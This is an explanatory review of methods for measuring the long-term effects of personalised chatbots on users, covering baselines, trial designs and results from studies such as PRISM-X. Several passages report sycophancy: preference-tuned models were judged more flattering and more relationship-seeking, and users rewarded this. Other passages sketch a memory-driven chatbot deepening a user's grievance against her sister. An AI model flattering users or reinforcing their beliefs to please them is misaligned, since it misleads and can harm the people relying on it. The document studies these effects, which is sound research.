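# Measuring the long-term effects of personalised chatbots on users

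## How a chatbot is fitted to one user, and how that could do harm

A personalised chatbot adapts its replies using information about the user. That information may be a job title typed into a settings page, notes from earlier conversations, or a record of which replies the user rated highly. Without it, the same software is a generic model that starts every conversation with the same setup for everyone. OpenAI gave ChatGPT its first memory feature in April 2024, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*, and its main competitors now have their own. Researchers want to know whether using a personalised chatbot for weeks or years harms people in ways that using the generic model would not.

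A formal definition comes from Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and the probability of each token depends on the text so far, $p(w_t \mid w_{<t})$. Personalisation adds the user to the condition:

$$p(w_t \mid w_{<t}, U_i)$$

Here $U_i$ is the information the system has about user $i$. The definition doesn't specify what $U_i$ contains or how it reaches the model, and both affect which harms are likely. Kirk and colleagues argue that profiling and invasions of privacy are more likely when a system infers traits from behaviour, and that explicit ratings do more to entrench a person's existing preferences.

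### Four ways to personalise

The simplest way to fit a chatbot to one user is to write a profile of them. The profile can go in the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before the user's first message. Either the user or software can write it. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a five-day trial of chatbots that gave relationship advice, a second model turned questionnaire answers into prose. For example, a high score on a "need for cognition" scale became "likes mental challenges". Such a profile stays the same until somebody edits it.

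A summary of past conversations grows as the person uses the chatbot. A model condenses what the user said, and the notes go into the instructions for the next session. Akbulut and colleagues gave this kind of memory to another group in their trial and regenerated the summary at the end of each day. Summaries leave out details, and the model that writes them determines which ones remain, so a complaint someone made once, in a bad mood, could stay in the notes for months as a standing fact about them.

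Developers can avoid that loss by giving the model the full history, word for word, but it may not fit in the context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. Venkatachary (2026) reports in *Building Personal Intelligence*, a Google paper, that Gemini 3 has a context window of 1 million tokens and that one user's emails and photos often exceed it by orders of magnitude. Google therefore searches the user's stored data and loads only the pieces that seem relevant to the request, a technique it calls "context packing".

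All three of these methods leave the model itself alone and change only the text in front of it. Preference fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, by training it further on people's choices between replies. Developers normally pool the choices of many people, but they can also tie them to one. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, started from 68,371 ratings by 1,500 people, which comes to about 46 each, very little to train on. Their method therefore gives each user a short learned code and not a separate model. The code takes up the space of ten tokens in front of the prompt, and it has the form

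$$e_i = V \cdot w_i$$

where $V$ is a bank of components that all users share and $w_i$ is the mix of them for user $i$. Training raises the probability of the reply the user preferred relative to the one the user passed over. It does this partly with the user's own code in place and partly with a generic code, which the model falls back on when it meets a stranger. A user can read a profile or a summary and object to it. Nobody can do that with a row of numbers.

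### What the large products do in 2026

Kirk and colleagues write in *PRISM-X* that deployed systems typically put information about the user into the system prompt, and that researchers have mostly used simulated users to test fine-tuning on individual preferences. The companies' pages are consistent with this account.

OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists the sources ChatGPT can use to personalise replies: custom instructions (a profile that the user writes), saved memories, past chats, files, and connected apps such as Gmail. The current version continually updates a summary of relevant context, but ChatGPT does not keep every detail or search the history for every reply. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude saves notes under separate topics during a conversation, and paying users can also have it search their old chats. Claude's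 memory is on by default for personal plans, but it leaves out subjects such as health, religion and politics unless the user opts in.

According to Google's *Personal Intelligence*, Gemini draws on custom instructions, past chats and any Google apps the user has connected. The app connections are off by default. Meta's *Building Toward a Smarter, More Personalized Assistant* (2025) describes a feature that lets Meta AI remember certain details from one-to-one chats on WhatsApp and Messenger.

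The products mostly combine a profile, summaries and search, so an experiment on one method tests only part of what people use. In a year-long study of ChatGPT, participants may have used two different systems under the same name, because OpenAI has substantially revised its memory system twice since 2024.

### The claimed benefits

Kirk and colleagues set out benefits and risks in one table, drawing on earlier lists of harms from AI, research into social media and recommender systems, and experiments in steering language models with human feedback. Very little direct evidence on personalised chatbots existed in 2024, and they did not rank the entries by likelihood or severity. Both the benefits and the risks in the table are best read as hypotheses.

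The most obvious benefit is that the user gets a useful answer with less typing. A tutor that knows what a pupil has already mastered can skip it, and legal information is more useful when the system knows which country's law applies. In *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, Woodward (2026) describes being at a tyre shop, where Gemini found his number plate in a photo and suggested tyres that suited his family's road trips. The example shows why someone would want the feature, though it is also an advertisement, since Woodward is the Google vice-president in charge of the app.

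Personalisation could also let a chatbot serve people with different beliefs without making one group's view the default. Kirk and colleagues cite an earlier model that favoured Western and American reference points when asked what a wedding looks like. Whatever a generic model assumes about weddings will be wrong for many people. Personalisation could help people whose dialect or disability the generic model handles badly. The table also lists companionship, because a user may feel better understood, and autonomy, on the grounds that a person who can shape a tool has more control over it than one who takes what the company ships. For society, Kirk and colleagues add higher productivity and a wider say in how models behave.

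### The harms to measure

Many of the risks come from the same properties as the benefits. For example, a person may come to depend on a chatbot that is unusually useful to them. Kirk and colleagues count both excessive use and blind trust in wrong answers as dependence, and they point out that a company paid by advertisers would gain from excessive use.

Excessive disclosure develops in a similar way. People are more likely to confide in a system that seems to understand them, and what they tell it helps it seem more understanding. The 2024 table covers this under two entries, anthropomorphism (treating software as if it were a person) and privacy.

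A third worry is that personalisation strengthens what a user already believes. Language models show sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter users when they should not, and a model given a user's opinions has more to agree with. Researchers can test whether personal information increases such agreement without involving human participants. If millions of people each hear their own views repeated back, groups may also drift apart, making society more polarised. A trial with a thousand separate participants can at most detect the individual shifts that would add up to polarisation.

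Later researchers have taken up two harms that fit poorly with the 2024 table. One is loss of autonomy. The table lists autonomy as a benefit, although, according to the text beside it, inferring who someone is could undermine their freedom to define themselves. Akbulut and colleagues add a concern from research on recommender systems, that personalisation may shape people's preferences while appearing to serve them, and so weaken their ability to make decisions that are authentically their own. Personalisation could increase autonomy for some users or in some designs and reduce it in others. Users who write their own instructions gain control that they don't get when a system infers their traits in the background.

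The other is displaced human contact, which has no entry in the table. Akbulut and colleagues cite experiments in which sycophantic advice from AI made people less willing to act kindly in a conflict, and in which repeated exposure affected how satisfied they were with their social lives. Those experiments concerned sycophancy, so they are evidence against personalisation only if it makes models more sycophantic or has a similar effect of its own.

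The table's other entries include job losses, unequal access, fraud and the environmental harm from computing. Following individual users over time would reveal little about any of these.

### From information to harm and back

For personalisation to do lasting harm through the user's own conversations, a chain of events has to occur:

1. Personal information changes the replies.
2. The replies change the user.
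3. The changed user supplies new information, which changes later replies.

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her sister is selfish, and the chatbot stores the remark. A month later, she asks whether to go to her sister's birthday party. The reply assumes the sister is selfish and suggests that the woman protect her time. She stays away, the sisters grow more distant, and her next message contains a new complaint for the chatbot to store. Each reply might look reasonable to an outsider who read only that reply.

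No one disputes that personal information changes a chatbot's replies, sometimes for the worse. Venkatachary lists "tunnel vision" as a known fault of Google's system. For example, a user who likes coffee shops and asks for a trip to Australia may get an itinerary built around coffee shops. It is much harder to establish whether such replies change the user, because people also change from using a chatbot several days running, personalised or not. Akbulut and colleagues attribute several of the changes they saw mainly to this repeated exposure.

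Whether new information about the user reaches the chatbot depends on the design. In the five-day trial, the memory group's summary grew every day, so a change in the user could affect later sessions. The group with questionnaire profiles kept the same profiles throughout, so what they said one day could not reach the chatbot the next. A single reply may do harm without this feedback, but the feedback could make a small effect grow. This is the main reason to expect a long study to find anything that a short one would miss.

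### What each method can observe

Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, to check whether personal information changes a model's replies. They ask the model the same question with and without a user profile and compare the answers, often using an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's replies against written criteria. No users take part, so a benchmark cannot measure whether anyone would have believed the answers.

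Researchers can observe the whole chain from personalisation to any harm in a trial with real people, if the trial lasts long enough and the chatbot keeps updating its information about the user as they talk. In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign each participant to a group, or arm. The arms then differ on average only in the chatbot they receive, so a later difference between them can be attributed to the chatbot. Studies that follow ordinary users over time can run for longer, but without random assignment it is hard to tell whether the chatbot made people lonely or lonely people chose the chatbot.

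In studies with simulated users, a language model plays the part of the person and talks to the chatbot for as many sessions as the researchers can afford. The chatbot's replies are real, so researchers can observe how personal information affects them. The user's reactions, and any new information that follows from them, are imitated, and their value depends on how closely the simulator behaves like a person. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk and colleagues ran the same experiment with people and with simulators. The simulators ranked the models in roughly the right order overall but predicted individual judgements poorly.

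Trials usually report an effect size and a 95% confidence interval. An effect size, written $d$, is a difference divided by a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread), though papers differ in which standard deviation they use. Akbulut and colleagues planned their trial to detect effects as small as $d = 0.30$. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of that size puts the average person in one arm at about the 62nd percentile of the other. A 95% confidence interval is a range around an estimate, computed by a procedure that would capture the true value in about 95 of every 100 repetitions of the study. An interval that runs from slight harm to slight benefit doesn't settle whether there was an effect, though readers often mistake it for proof that there was none.

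Studies have so far used "long-term" to mean anything from five days to about a year. *Tailored to you* had participants talk to the chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day for five days, which is less than two hours in total. *PRISM-X* participants used the model trained on their ratings only during the experiment, which took 52 minutes on average, although they had given those ratings two years earlier. By contrast, someone who has used ChatGPT's memory since OpenAI first released it has more than two years of exposure.

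## What the personalised chatbot should be compared with

Suppose a woman talks to a personalised chatbot every day for a month and is lonelier at the end than at the start. To attribute this to personalisation, researchers need to know how lonely she would have been without it, which could mean using a generic chatbot or no chatbot at all.

Statisticians deal with this by defining potential outcomes, the results that one person would have under each option. Let $Y(P)$ be the woman's loneliness at the end of the month if she uses the personalised chatbot, $Y(G)$ if she uses the generic one, and $Y(0)$ if she uses none. Only one of these outcomes happens. The outcome researchers compare it with is the counterfactual baseline, which they have to estimate, usually from other people. In a randomised trial, the average score in each arm estimates what the average would have been if everyone had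 been assigned to that arm.

Adding and subtracting $Y(G)$ splits the difference between a personalised chatbot and no chatbot into two parts:

$$Y(P) - Y(0) = [Y(P) - Y(G)] + [Y(G) - Y(0)]$$

Only the first bracket is the effect of personalisation. The second is the effect of having a chatbot at all, including the effect of the time it takes up.

The two effects can have opposite signs. Suppose the woman's loneliness, on a 100-point scale, would be 50 with no chatbot, 44 with the generic one and 47 with the personalised one. A trial against no chatbot would correctly find that the personalised chatbot cut her loneliness by 3 points, but personalisation itself added 3 points, so she would have been less lonely with the generic one. If the scores were instead 50, 56 and 56, a trial against the generic chatbot would correctly find no effect of personalisation, but it would not show that both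 chatbots made her lonelier.

The right comparison depends on the decision. A company choosing whether to turn memory on by default needs to know the effect of personalisation, while a parent choosing whether a teenager should have the app at all needs to know the total effect of using it.

There are other possible baselines, and each gives the difference another meaning:

| Baseline | What the difference contains |
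|---|---|
| No chatbot | Everything about using a personalised chatbot, including the time spent |
| Another activity | The chatbot's effects minus the effects of that activity |
| The generic model | The user's information, plus any instructions for using it |
| A model told to personalise but given no information | The user's information alone |
| The same model with another person's profile | The benefit of the right profile plus the damage from the wrong one |
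| A model tuned on pooled preferences | Tailoring to one person, beyond what pleases people in general |

### No chatbot, or something else to do

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to nine conditions, which combined three ways of talking (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive one) with three kinds of topic (personal, non-personal or the participant's choice). All nine conditions involved using ChatGPT, so the trial did not measure $Y(0)$. By the end, participants were slightly less lonely and also socialised slightly less with other people. Attributing either change to ChatGPT assumes that participants would otherwise have stayed as they were on the first day. Fang and colleagues warn that holidays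 or the season could explain both changes.

Random assignment supports comparisons among the nine conditions, but the main analysis weakens them by adjusting for how long people talked each day, which the conditions themselves affected. People talked for an average of 4.35 minutes a day with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the expressive voice. Someone who talked for six minutes a day was unusually keen for the text group but typical of the expressive-voice group. Comparing people who talked for equal times therefore compares different sorts of people, which random assignment is supposed to prevent.

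A similar problem affects the trial's best-known result, that heavier users ended up lonelier and more emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum, so loneliness may have led to heavier use. The trial also can't be used to estimate the effect of personalisation, because none of the conditions varied it.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, included a group that came closer to having no chatbot. In their study, 2,028 UK adults talked to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks, while 1,506 others recruited from the same pool had one conversation and took a final survey a month later. The changes in this second group give some idea of how people change in a month anyway. Their outcomes only approximate $Y(0)$, because the one conversation might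 have had an effect and participants could still use other chatbots during the month.

A control group that uses no chatbot would be hard to arrange now. Nearly half of the participants in the trial by Fang and colleagues already used ChatGPT by text at least a few times a week, so researchers would have to ask many people to stop, and stopping could have effects of its own. A five-week trial by Chandra and colleagues (2025), which Guingrich and Graziano (2025) describe in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, avoided this by telling its control group to use AI and the internet as they normally would. The trial therefore compared encouraged use with ordinary use, and the size of that contrast depends on how much the control group was already using AI.

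Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least 10 minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or, as the control, playing the *New York Times* word games Wordle, Connections and the Mini Crossword. They chose the games because both tasks are solitary, involve typing words, and have similar websites, rewards and adverts to subscribe. Both groups also had the same payments, surveys and interviews, so simply having a daily task and a researcher checking on it could not explain a difference between them.

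Among the 155 people who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how they thought the task had affected their relationships. The chatbot group reported a stronger desire for company and support after one week (1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale) and after two, but not after three. The comparison can't show whether Replika increased that desire or the word games reduced it, because a substitute activity can have effects of its own.

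The null results also do not rule out a modest effect. With about 78 people per group, a standard comparison of averages has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of roughly $d = 0.45$, so it could easily have missed an effect of 0.30, the size that Akbulut and colleagues designed their trial to detect.

The word games were most useful for interpreting a correlation. Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike also reported a bigger impact on their social lives, with a rank correlation of 0.52 (where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect one). People in the word-game group also attributed human qualities to the games, and the same correlation in that group was 0.33. Some of the link may therefore come from people who give high ratings to whatever they are asked to rate, rather than from anything specific to chatbots.

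Four weeks after the trial, Guingrich and Graziano asked participants whether they had kept using Replika or playing the games. Of the 65 people who replied from each group, 40 had kept playing the games and 14 had kept using Replika. This is evidence that Replika was less habit-forming than the games, but the games were very popular, so they set a fairly demanding standard. The trial included only one version of Replika, so it could not have separated the effect of personalisation from the effect of having a chatbot, even if it had found a large difference between the groups.

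### The same chatbot without the information

To isolate the effect of personalisation, researchers can give the control group the same chatbot without the user's information. Akbulut and colleagues did this in their five-day trial. In their four-week trial, Kirk and colleagues randomised the chatbot's access to past conversations, the topic, and how strongly the chatbot tried to form a relationship with the user. Because they varied memory independently, they could estimate its effect separately from that of a friendlier chatbot.

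In practice the two versions usually differ in more than information. A model with access to someone's history also needs instructions about what to do with it, and those instructions can change its style. Let $Y(I)$ be the outcome with a model that has the instructions to personalise but no information. Then

$$Y(P) - Y(G) = [Y(P) - Y(I)] + [Y(I) - Y(G)]$$

where the first bracket is the effect of the information and the second the effect of the instructions. Akbulut and colleagues ended up with this baseline for one day. In the first session their memory group had no past conversations to draw on, but its chatbot already had the instructions, and participants already differed from the control group in how willing they were to take its advice. From the second day on, every chatbot with the instructions also had information, so nobody can separate the two in the later results.

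Whether to separate the effects of the instructions and the data depends on the question. Commercial chatbots come with both, so a regulator assessing a product would want to measure their combined effect. Someone who wants to know whether a chatbot's knowledge of a person is harmful needs $Y(I)$, which would take few extra resources to add as a permanent arm.

Another option is to compare the personalised chatbot with one given another person's profile. The model then receives the same kind of text in both conditions, so the only difference seems to be how well the profile fits the user. However, another person's profile also differs in subject matter, and it may itself do harm.

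Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, measured how much the choice of comparison matters. Their system sorted news articles into 15 categories using six earlier articles linked to a user. It was right 79.4% of the time with the user's own history and 69.2% with a random other user's, a gap of 10.1 points (figures are rounded). The gap fell to 3.6 points with a similar user's history. It fell to 0.9 points with an artificial history assembled from other people's articles to match the original in category and wording, so most of the benefit of the user's own history over a random user's came from its topic.

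They also trained a version with no history, which scored 77.1%. Compared with that version, the user's own history raised the score by 2.3 points, while a stranger's history lowered it by 7.9. More than three quarters of the original gap came from the stranger's history making the system worse.

These accuracy scores come from a sorting task in which no one's wellbeing was at stake, but the same arithmetic applies to harms. If a chatbot flatters people more when given their own profile than when given a stranger's, the right profile may have increased the flattery or the wrong one may have reduced it. Only a condition with no profile can distinguish these explanations, and the benchmark in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) includes one alongside its matched and mismatched profiles.

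Romanova and colleagues also tested users whose data had not been used in training. The advantage of using a person's own history instead of a similar user's was 3.2 points for users in the training data and 0.65 points for new users (95% interval −1.1 to 2.2). Part of the apparent benefit of someone's own history may therefore have come from the system recognising users it had trained on.

### A model tuned on everyone's preferences

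When a chatbot is personalised by preference fine-tuning, the natural baseline is a model tuned on ratings pooled from many people. Training on ratings can make a model more appealing to almost everyone, whoever supplied the ratings. If researchers compare the personalised model with an untuned one, they will credit personalisation with improvements that other people's ratings would also have produced.

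*PRISM-X* includes it. Kirk and colleagues went back to people who had rated chatbot replies in 2023, and 530 of them, from 52 countries, took part in a new experiment in 2025. Each person talked to four models without knowing which was which:

- The base model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model that Meta had already tuned on general preferences.
- The pooled model was the base model after further training on everyone's 2023 ratings.
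- The individually tuned model had similar training, plus the short learned code for that participant.
- The prompted model had a description of the participant in its instructions, covering either demographics alone or demographics and a summary of their preferences written by GPT-4o. For some participants it ran on a larger version of Llama.

Participants went through four rounds on different subjects: anything they liked, their values, something controversial and their emotional wellbeing. In each round they wrote one opening message, saw a reply from each of the four models and picked a favourite. They then talked to all four side by side for at least two minutes, ranked them, rated them from 0 to 100 and said what they would hypothetically pay for a weekly subscription. The experiment produced 8,473 conversations.

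| Model | Favourite first reply | Rating against base (95% interval) | Weekly price against base | Average first reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individually tuned | 31.8% | +5.78 (4.47 to 7.10) | +$0.43 | 355 characters |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.33 (3.00 to 5.65) | +$0.33 | 355 characters |
| Base | 22.0% | – | – | 306 characters |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.61 (−4.93 to −2.30) | −$0.22 | 262 characters |

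With only the base model for comparison, individual tuning appears to be worth 5.78 points. The pooled model splits that figure in the same way as before:

$$5.78 = (5.78 - 4.33) + 4.33 = 1.45 + 4.33$$

Tailoring to the person accounted for 1.45 points, about a quarter of the gain. The rest came from training on ratings from a diverse group of people. The 1.45-point difference was statistically significant on the 0–100 scale, but the two tuned models were not clearly different when participants ranked the models after the full conversations.

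The estimate that tailoring accounts for a quarter of the gain is rough. About 6.7% of conversations contained an error message in place of a reply, and the pooled model had more hardware failures than the others. A failure on the first turn lowered a model's score by about 56 points, so the pooled model's score depends heavily on how the analysis treats failures. Kirk and colleagues tried six approaches. Tailoring accounted for 64% of the gain when they ignored the errors and 7% when they excluded everyone who had seen one. The 64% figure is the least believable because it treats the effect of hardware failures as an effect of pooled training. The three approaches that dropped affected data all put the share below 15%, so "a quarter or less" is a reasonable summary.

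The quarter may also be too low, because the pooled ratings included the participants' own. Kirk and colleagues point out that if people returned to the subjects they had discussed two years earlier, pooled training might already have partly fitted the model to them. A stricter baseline would leave each person's ratings out of the pool, but that would require training a separate model for every participant or small group.

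Reply length complicates all these comparisons. People tend to prefer longer replies, and in *PRISM-X* each extra 100 characters in a first reply multiplied its odds of being chosen by 1.57. Both tuned models wrote more than the base model. When Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the individually tuned model kept a significant lead over the base model, while the pooled model lost more of its advantage. This suggests that tailoring did more than make replies longer. But the adjusted figures aren't necessarily the right ones, because if training on someone's ratings makes a model wordier and the person likes it better for that, the extra words are part of the effect. Adjusting for length estimates only what tuning would have done had it left length unchanged.

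The prompted model did worse than the base model, which had no information about the participant. Much of this difference also seems to be due to the length of its replies, which were the shortest. After adjusting for length, its deficit in the choices and rankings was no longer significant. Kirk and colleagues caution that they used small models and did not optimise the prompts, so the result may not hold for large commercial products, which personalise mostly through prompts. For participants who used the larger Llama, the prompted and base models also differed in size, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of prompting.

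Participants also picked the reply that felt most personalised to them. The four models ranked in the same order on this question as on preference, so the base model felt more personal than the model with participants' details in its instructions. People evidently use "personalised" partly to mean "good". A study that compares users who say their chatbot is personalised with users who say it isn't could therefore be measuring satisfaction.

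Users can like a model that harms them. In *PRISM-X*, an LLM judge scored the tuned models as more sycophantic than the others by 0.50 on a 10-point scale, and as more inclined to seek a relationship with the user by 0.63. Participants rewarded both traits. But this analysis groups the individually tuned and pooled models together, so it shows that preference fine-tuning increases sycophancy, but not whether tailoring to one person increases it further.

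### Why the baseline gets harder over time

The cleanest comparison in *PRISM-X* was the choice among opening replies, because all four models had received the same message and only the models differed. After that, participants responded to what each model had written, so the conversations diverged. By the fifth turn, a long conversation could mean that the model's long replies had made the person like it, or that the person liked the model and so kept talking. Kirk and colleagues therefore used first replies to study length.

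Over months this gets much worse. What a user tells a chatbot in June depends on how it answered in May, so the history is itself an outcome of personalisation. Let $H_P$ be the history that builds up with a personalised chatbot, including the changes in the user's life, and $H_G$ the one that builds up with a generic chatbot. The full effect by June is then

$$Y(P, H_P) - Y(G, H_G) = [Y(P, H_P) - Y(G, H_P)] + [Y(G, H_P) - Y(G, H_G)]$$

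The new term, $Y(G, H_P)$, is the outcome for someone who has had a personalised chatbot for months and now switches memory off. The first bracket is the difference that switching memory off makes today. The second is the effect that remains from the earlier months. For example, if the woman whose chatbot steered her away from her sister's party deleted its notes the next morning, she would still have missed the party. A study that only switches memory off for existing users will not measure this second effect.

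Romanova and colleagues measured a version of this in their sorting experiment. When they hid user histories at test time from a system trained with them, its accuracy fell by 4.8 points. With the histories, that system was only 2.3 points more accurate than one that had never had them. More than half of the apparent benefit therefore reflected the harm of removing something the system had come to rely on. People adapt too. Someone used to a chatbot that knows her circumstances may have stopped explaining them, so her first week without its memory would make memory look more valuable than it was.

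Researchers could give the same transcript to a personalised and a generic model and compare their next replies. This is a sound way to measure the effect of personalisation on one reply, but it removes the feedback between user and chatbot that a long study is meant to capture.

Comparing people with themselves has a similar drawback. It is efficient because personality and circumstances largely cancel out, and it worked in *PRISM-X*, where the outcome was an immediate opinion. Even there, the models affected one another's scores: each rival that failed on its first turn raised the ratings of the working models by 1.69 points. To study loneliness, participants would have to use the versions in sequence, say a month with memory and then a month without, and the effects of the first month would carry over into the second. Medical researchers leave a gap between treatments so that the first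 drug can leave the body. It is hard to say how long the gap would need to be here, because the effects might include a new habit of confiding in software or a quarrel with a sister.

A remaining difficulty is that participants can use other chatbots outside the trial. In *PRISM-X*, the share of people using language models daily rose from 5.3% in 2023 to 32.3% in 2025, and the share who had never used one fell from 19.4% to 2.1%. A person in the generic arm may also use a chatbot at home that has been personalised to her for two years. Her outcome is then no longer strictly $Y(G)$, and the gap between the arms will probably shrink. If a third of the generic arm got the full effect of personalisation elsewhere, and the personalised arm gained nothing extra from its own outside use, the trial would show two thirds of the true difference.

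Akbulut and colleagues checked for this by controlling for participants' use of AI outside the study, and their results held. That is reassuring for a five-day trial, but the same check could mislead in a longer one. People assigned to a chatbot that doesn't store past conversations might use their own chatbots more often, and outside use would then be an effect of the assignment. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking about outside use before the trial starts, but they would miss anyone who changes their habits during it.

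## Measuring change over repeated sessions

To find out how a chatbot changes people, researchers have to measure the same people more than once. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that some changes in how users think, develop and relate to others might not appear during a short interaction. The five-day trial by Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind is a useful model because they questioned participants after every session and compared a generic chatbot with two personalised ones. Five days is short, but researchers running longer trials face most of the same problems of analysis.

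### How the trial worked

Akbulut and colleagues recruited people through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. An intake survey, completed by 1,381 people in a median of 26 minutes, covered their work, income, personality, politics, moral values, hobbies and recent life events, such as a divorce or the loss of a job. Participants in every arm completed the survey, so disclosing this information can't explain a difference between the arms. The survey arm's chatbot received the answers, the memory arm's chatbot had its daily summaries instead, and the generic chatbot had neither.

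Participants discussed a set topic each day, in this order: what makes a relationship healthy, how they show affection, their boundaries with someone in their life, a time someone hurt them, and a difficult conversation they needed to have. After each session they rated how competent, useful and appropriate the chatbot had been, whether the conversation felt intimate or deep, and whether they would act on the advice. They also chose one of seven pictures to show how close they felt to the chatbot. They answered other questions only before the first session and after the last, including how comfortable they would be asking various people for advice.

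Akbulut and colleagues preregistered the trial, recording their main outcomes and planned analyses in advance. Preregistration makes it harder for researchers to search the data for a striking result and present it as the one they set out to find. The main outcomes were closeness, over-reliance, self-disclosure, comfort with asking for advice, and regret about what participants had shared.

At the end, participants took a separate test of over-reliance. They had to list up to 20 uses for a paperclip, with a promised bonus for valid ones, and could open a window of suggestions from an AI assistant. Ten suggestions were plausible, such as opening a phone's SIM tray, and ten were supposed to be impossible, such as extending a wifi signal. The score was the number of impossible suggestions a participant copied. Everyone saw the same suggestions, and none concerned relationships, so the test measured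 whether trust built in one kind of conversation carried over to another. Some of the "impossible" uses are debatable. For example, a magnetised paperclip can work as a compass needle.

On average, participants in the memory arm copied 0.12 more impossible suggestions than those in the generic arm, and participants in the survey arm copied 0.17 more. Neither difference was statistically significant, as each estimate had a standard error (roughly, how much it would vary between repetitions of the study) of 0.20. Participants in the memory arm also copied 0.48 more plausible suggestions, with a p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if there were really none) of 0.027. This is weak evidence of harm because copying good suggestions isn't a mistake, but it may mean that memory made people more willing to use an assistant.

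### Separating exposure from personalisation

Five ratings from one person don't count as five independent pieces of evidence, because someone who feels close to a chatbot on Monday will probably feel close to it on Tuesday. Akbulut and colleagues therefore used a mixed-effects model, which estimates average patterns while allowing each person to have their own. For an outcome measured every day, it can be written as

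$$y_{it} = \beta_0 + \beta_M M_i + \beta_S S_i + \beta_T t + \beta_{MT} M_i t + \beta_{ST} S_i t + u_i + v_i t + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here $y_{it}$ is participant $i$'s rating, and $t$ is the number of sessions since the first, from 0 to 4. $M_i$ is 1 for people in the memory arm, $S_i$ is 1 for people in the survey arm, and each is 0 otherwise, so both are 0 in the generic arm.

- $\beta_0$ is the average rating in the generic arm after the first session.
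- $\beta_M$ and $\beta_S$ are the gaps between each personalised arm and the generic arm after the first session.
- $\beta_T$ is the change per session in the generic arm, which Akbulut and colleagues interpret as the effect of repeated exposure.
- $\beta_{MT}$ and $\beta_{ST}$ are the arm × session interactions. They give the extra change per session in each personalised arm, which is what personalisation adds over time.
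- $u_i$ and $v_i$ are the participant terms: how far one person's starting level and rate of change differ from the average.
- $\varepsilon_{it}$ is the day-to-day variation that remains.

*Analyzing Clustered Data* explains that a model like this treats the participants as a random sample from a larger population. This suits researchers who want to draw conclusions about people outside the study.

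For closeness, $\beta_T$ was 0.15 points on the seven-point scale. Over the four steps from the first session to the last, that comes to a rise of 0.60 points with the generic chatbot. Adding the interactions gives 0.72 points with memory and 0.52 with the survey profile, but the differences between these rises were not significant. Most of the other daily ratings followed a similar pattern:

| Daily rating | Change per session, generic arm | Extra per session with memory | Extra per session with survey profile |
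|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness | +0.15 | +0.03 | −0.02 |
| Usefulness | +0.14 | +0.04 | +0.02 |
| Conversation felt intimate or deep | +0.11 | +0.04 | −0.01 |
| Would act on the advice | +0.08 | +0.02 | +0.05 (p = 0.046) |

These figures support the claim by Akbulut and colleagues that exposure mattered more than personalisation, at least for the growth in closeness. The closeness interactions had standard errors of 0.03, so the 95% interval for the extra growth per session is about −0.03 to +0.09 points with memory and −0.08 to +0.04 with the survey profile. Even the top of the memory interval is smaller than the growth of 0.15 points a session, but it is more than half that size, so memory could have made closeness grow 50% faster without the trial detecting it.

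$\beta_T$ may reflect more than exposure. The topic changed every day, apparently in the same order for everyone, and planning a difficult conversation with a relative may feel more intimate than listing the ingredients of a good relationship. People might also answer a question differently the fifth time they see it. However, ratings of how appropriate the chatbot's behaviour was stayed flat, so participants weren't simply rating everything higher as the week went on. Since these influences were the same in every arm, they don't bias the interaction terms.

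To test the effect of exposure itself, researchers have to randomise how much people use AI. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The longer break made people less lonely than the shorter one (β = −0.10, p = 0.03) and led them to spend more time socialising. Most participants used AI mainly for practical tasks, so the result may not apply to people who regularly discuss their personal lives with a chatbot. It does show that exposure can affect people's social lives even when they don't use AI for company. But comparing chatbot use with no use can't isolate the effect of personalisation.

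### The gap on the first day

After the first session, participants who used a personalised chatbot were less willing to act on its advice than those in the generic arm. The gap on a seven-point scale was 0.34 points for the memory arm (p = 0.003) and 0.39 for the survey arm (p < 0.001). Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that seems to know people before building rapport may feel presumptuous, which would put them off its advice.

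That explanation doesn't work for the memory arm, whose chatbot had the instructions for personalising but no memories yet. The instructions told it that very few of its responses should be generic and, wrongly, that the user's personal context was available. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the different instructions may explain the gap.

The survey arm had a profile as well as the instructions, so subtracting one gap from the other gives a rough estimate of what the profile added:

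$$-0.39 - (-0.34) = -0.05$$

A gap nearly as large as the survey arm's therefore appeared in an arm where the chatbot had no personal information. The estimate is imprecise, and the profile could have had a modest effect, but the first day's results provide little evidence that people were reacting to the chatbot having their personal information.

The instructions may also have differed on emotional tone. During a pilot, the chatbot sometimes made conversations more emotional than the user had. Akbulut and colleagues write that they changed the instructions in all arms to prevent this, but in the prompts printed in their appendix, only the personalised version includes instructions to match the user's tone and not escalate the emotion. If those are the prompts they used, the generic chatbot may have been more dramatic, which may have made its advice seem more worth acting on.

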